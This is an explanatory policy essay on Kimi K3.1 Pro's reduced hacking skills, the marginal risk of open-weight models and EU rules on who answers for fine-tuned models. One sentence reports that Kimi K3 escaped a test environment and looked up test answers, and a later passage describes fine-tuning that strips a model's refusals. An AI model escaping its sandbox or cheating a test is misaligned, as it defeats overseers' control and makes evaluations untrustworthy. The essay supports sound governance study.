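Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in early November. During development, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at breaking into software. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

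It then measured the effect with a test that uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. The earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

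The precaution worked, but not very well. It cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). The failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but that matters less when an attacker can choose between targets. If a company's systems have two such flaws and the results are independent, the released model would exploit at least one of them 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.19²), compared with 99 percent for the uncut version and 56 percent for Kimi K3. The test covers flaws that are already known, so a company that installs security updates promptly is much safer, but many hospitals do not manage to do this.

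The model still seems useful for legitimate work after the cuts. It scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent, though Moonshot did not say how the model would have scored without the cuts.

Moonshot defends its release by saying that open models should not extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also says open access helps defenders, such as teams checking code that nobody has reviewed for years. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so an attacker could already get a better tool for free. Moonshot's release therefore added little risk by the marginal-risk standard that Bommasani and colleagues recommend.

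However, this defence means that the ability of open models can rise without limit if every open provider may go as far as the last one went, or stay a few months behind the closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two leading open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on hacking tests, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in Import AI, 2026). A few months give defenders some useful time to prepare. But closed models come with monitoring and account bans, so an open model with a slightly lower score may still be more dangerous.

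A law could require providers to take a precaution or to achieve a result. Moonshot's cuts to its training data would satisfy a law that only required filtering. A law that required providers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level would have to specify whether Moonshot's figure of 81 percent is acceptable. For open weights, the test should also include an attempt to undo the precaution, because someone who has the kind of data Moonshot removed could train the model on it and raise the score above its level at release.

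Maier suggests that other developers could be asked to report the same comparison, with and without a safeguard. This disclosure duty would be useful even before anyone agrees on an acceptable score, because it would stop a provider from presenting a weak safeguard as a strong one. It would cost more than a written report, since the provider has to train part of the model twice.

Incident reporting is less useful for open models than for closed ones. Constantin notes that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up the test answers online. If a copy did the same on a stranger's computer, Moonshot, the model's developer, might never find out. The duty to report would have to apply to whoever was running the copy.

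### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many European businesses adapt existing models instead of training their own. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that a firm making a small modification should not carry all the duties of a provider. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines therefore treat a downstream developer as the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

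Meta used about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, so the threshold for modifying that model is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. By the same formula, a developer would have to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. If the discharge-letter firm trained it on 10,000 sample letters of 1,000 tokens each, it would use 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, which is 1/500,000 of the threshold.

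A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original compute has to use a substitute threshold, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. For the Llama model, the second figure would lower the threshold from 5 trillion tokens to about 79 billion, so a provider that keeps its compute figures secret could impose duties on its customers.

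A modifier that crosses the one-third threshold must document only its own changes and data. If the original model had systemic risk, though, the modifier takes on the full systemic-risk duties for the new version and must notify the Commission, because the original provider could not have foreseen what such a large change would do. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the threshold applies only to downstream developers, and that a provider's changes to its own model never create a new model.

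The Commission admits that few modifications meet the threshold today. The rule protects thousands of small firms from duties meant for others, and a firm can usually apply it with simple arithmetic. But a dangerous change can take very little compute. Training the Llama model on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each to make it stop refusing harmful requests takes 2.1 × 10^17 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the threshold.

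The guidelines leave some room for such a case, because the test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication of that. But a firm that relied on the figure could reasonably complain if the Commission ignored it.

A firm can also become a provider without modifying the model. If a provider outside the EU clearly excludes use in the EU, and a European firm builds the model into a product anyway, the guidelines treat that firm as the model's provider, so it would have to document a model it did not train.

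### Who should answer for a modification

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with risky modifications. The most direct is to hold downstream developers responsible for the changes they make, through duties such as testing the modified model for new dangerous abilities and reporting incidents. But downstream developers are numerous, ranging from individuals to large corporations, and some know too little about the underlying model to test it well. A law would need criteria to pick out the few whose changes could raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

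Another option is to make the original provider guard against harmful modifications, for example by limiting how customers can retrain its model. There are few such providers, and they have more money and knowledge than those who modify their models. But they cannot anticipate every change, and if they fear a penalty they may forbid harmless changes too. If their safeguards failed, the regulator might have no power over the modifier. This option also works much better for a model on the provider's servers than for published weights, where the provider can do little except make the safeguards harder to remove or decide not to publish.

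The lightest option is to clarify how the law of negligence applies to downstream developers, or to issue voluntary guidance. This would spare small firms new rules but would keep all the weaknesses of liability.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now, along with duties on original providers that cover some of the risk from modifications. They would add narrow duties for downstream developers if those developers could still raise the risk too far. This order seems right for well-meaning firms. They cite research that found further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it, so guidance to repeat the safety tests could help a firm that only meant to improve its discharge letters.

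Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a sliding scale. Hacker is a law professor in Frankfurt (Oder) and Holweg a management professor at Oxford. They would make duties grow with the extent of the modification and with the severity and likelihood of the harm. Their test combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured search for risks that the change creates or makes worse. Applied to the Llama model, with one more invented modifier, the two approaches might come out like this:

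| Modification | Share of original compute | One-third rule | Sliding scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 10,000 discharge letters | 0.00007% | No provider duties | Light duties overall, but careful tests of doses |
| Training on 1,000 examples to stop refusals | 0.000003% | Probably no provider duties | Heavy duties, because the harm could be severe |
| Training on 6 trillion tokens of Dutch novels and news | 40% | Becomes a provider | Documentation of a large change, with moderate testing |

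The sliding scale fits the danger better but is harder to apply, because two honest people can disagree about how likely a harm is. Hacker and Holweg borrow an engineering method called failure mode and effects analysis, which ranks possible failures by how severe they are, how often they occur and how hard they are to detect. Engineers often score each factor from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. With invented scores, a wrong dose might get 9 × 3 × 4 = 108, and help with a biological weapon 10 × 1 × 5 = 50. The weapon would then rank below the wrong dose, so a regulator using this method would need a separate rule for the most severe harms.

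They also want the original provider to test the basic model under standard conditions and keep a copy, and the modifier to test its own version in the setting where people will use it. If something went wrong, investigators could give the same request to both versions. A fault that appeared only in the modified version would suggest that the modifier caused it. This would help the discharge-letter firm, which otherwise has no good way to show that an invented dose came from the model it bought.

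Hacker and Holweg would simplify compliance for small firms but keep them fully liable. Anyone who substantially modified a model would count as its manufacturer under the EU's revised product liability rules and might have to compensate people harmed by a defect. This takes account of both the firm's limited budget and the victim's claim, as long as the firm has enough money or insurance to pay.

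These rules would do little about a person who strips the safeguards from an open model and uploads the result anonymously. The website hosting the upload could remove it, but copies would probably survive. It is more reliable to act earlier, when the original provider can still test what its model does without the safeguards and decide whether to publish it.
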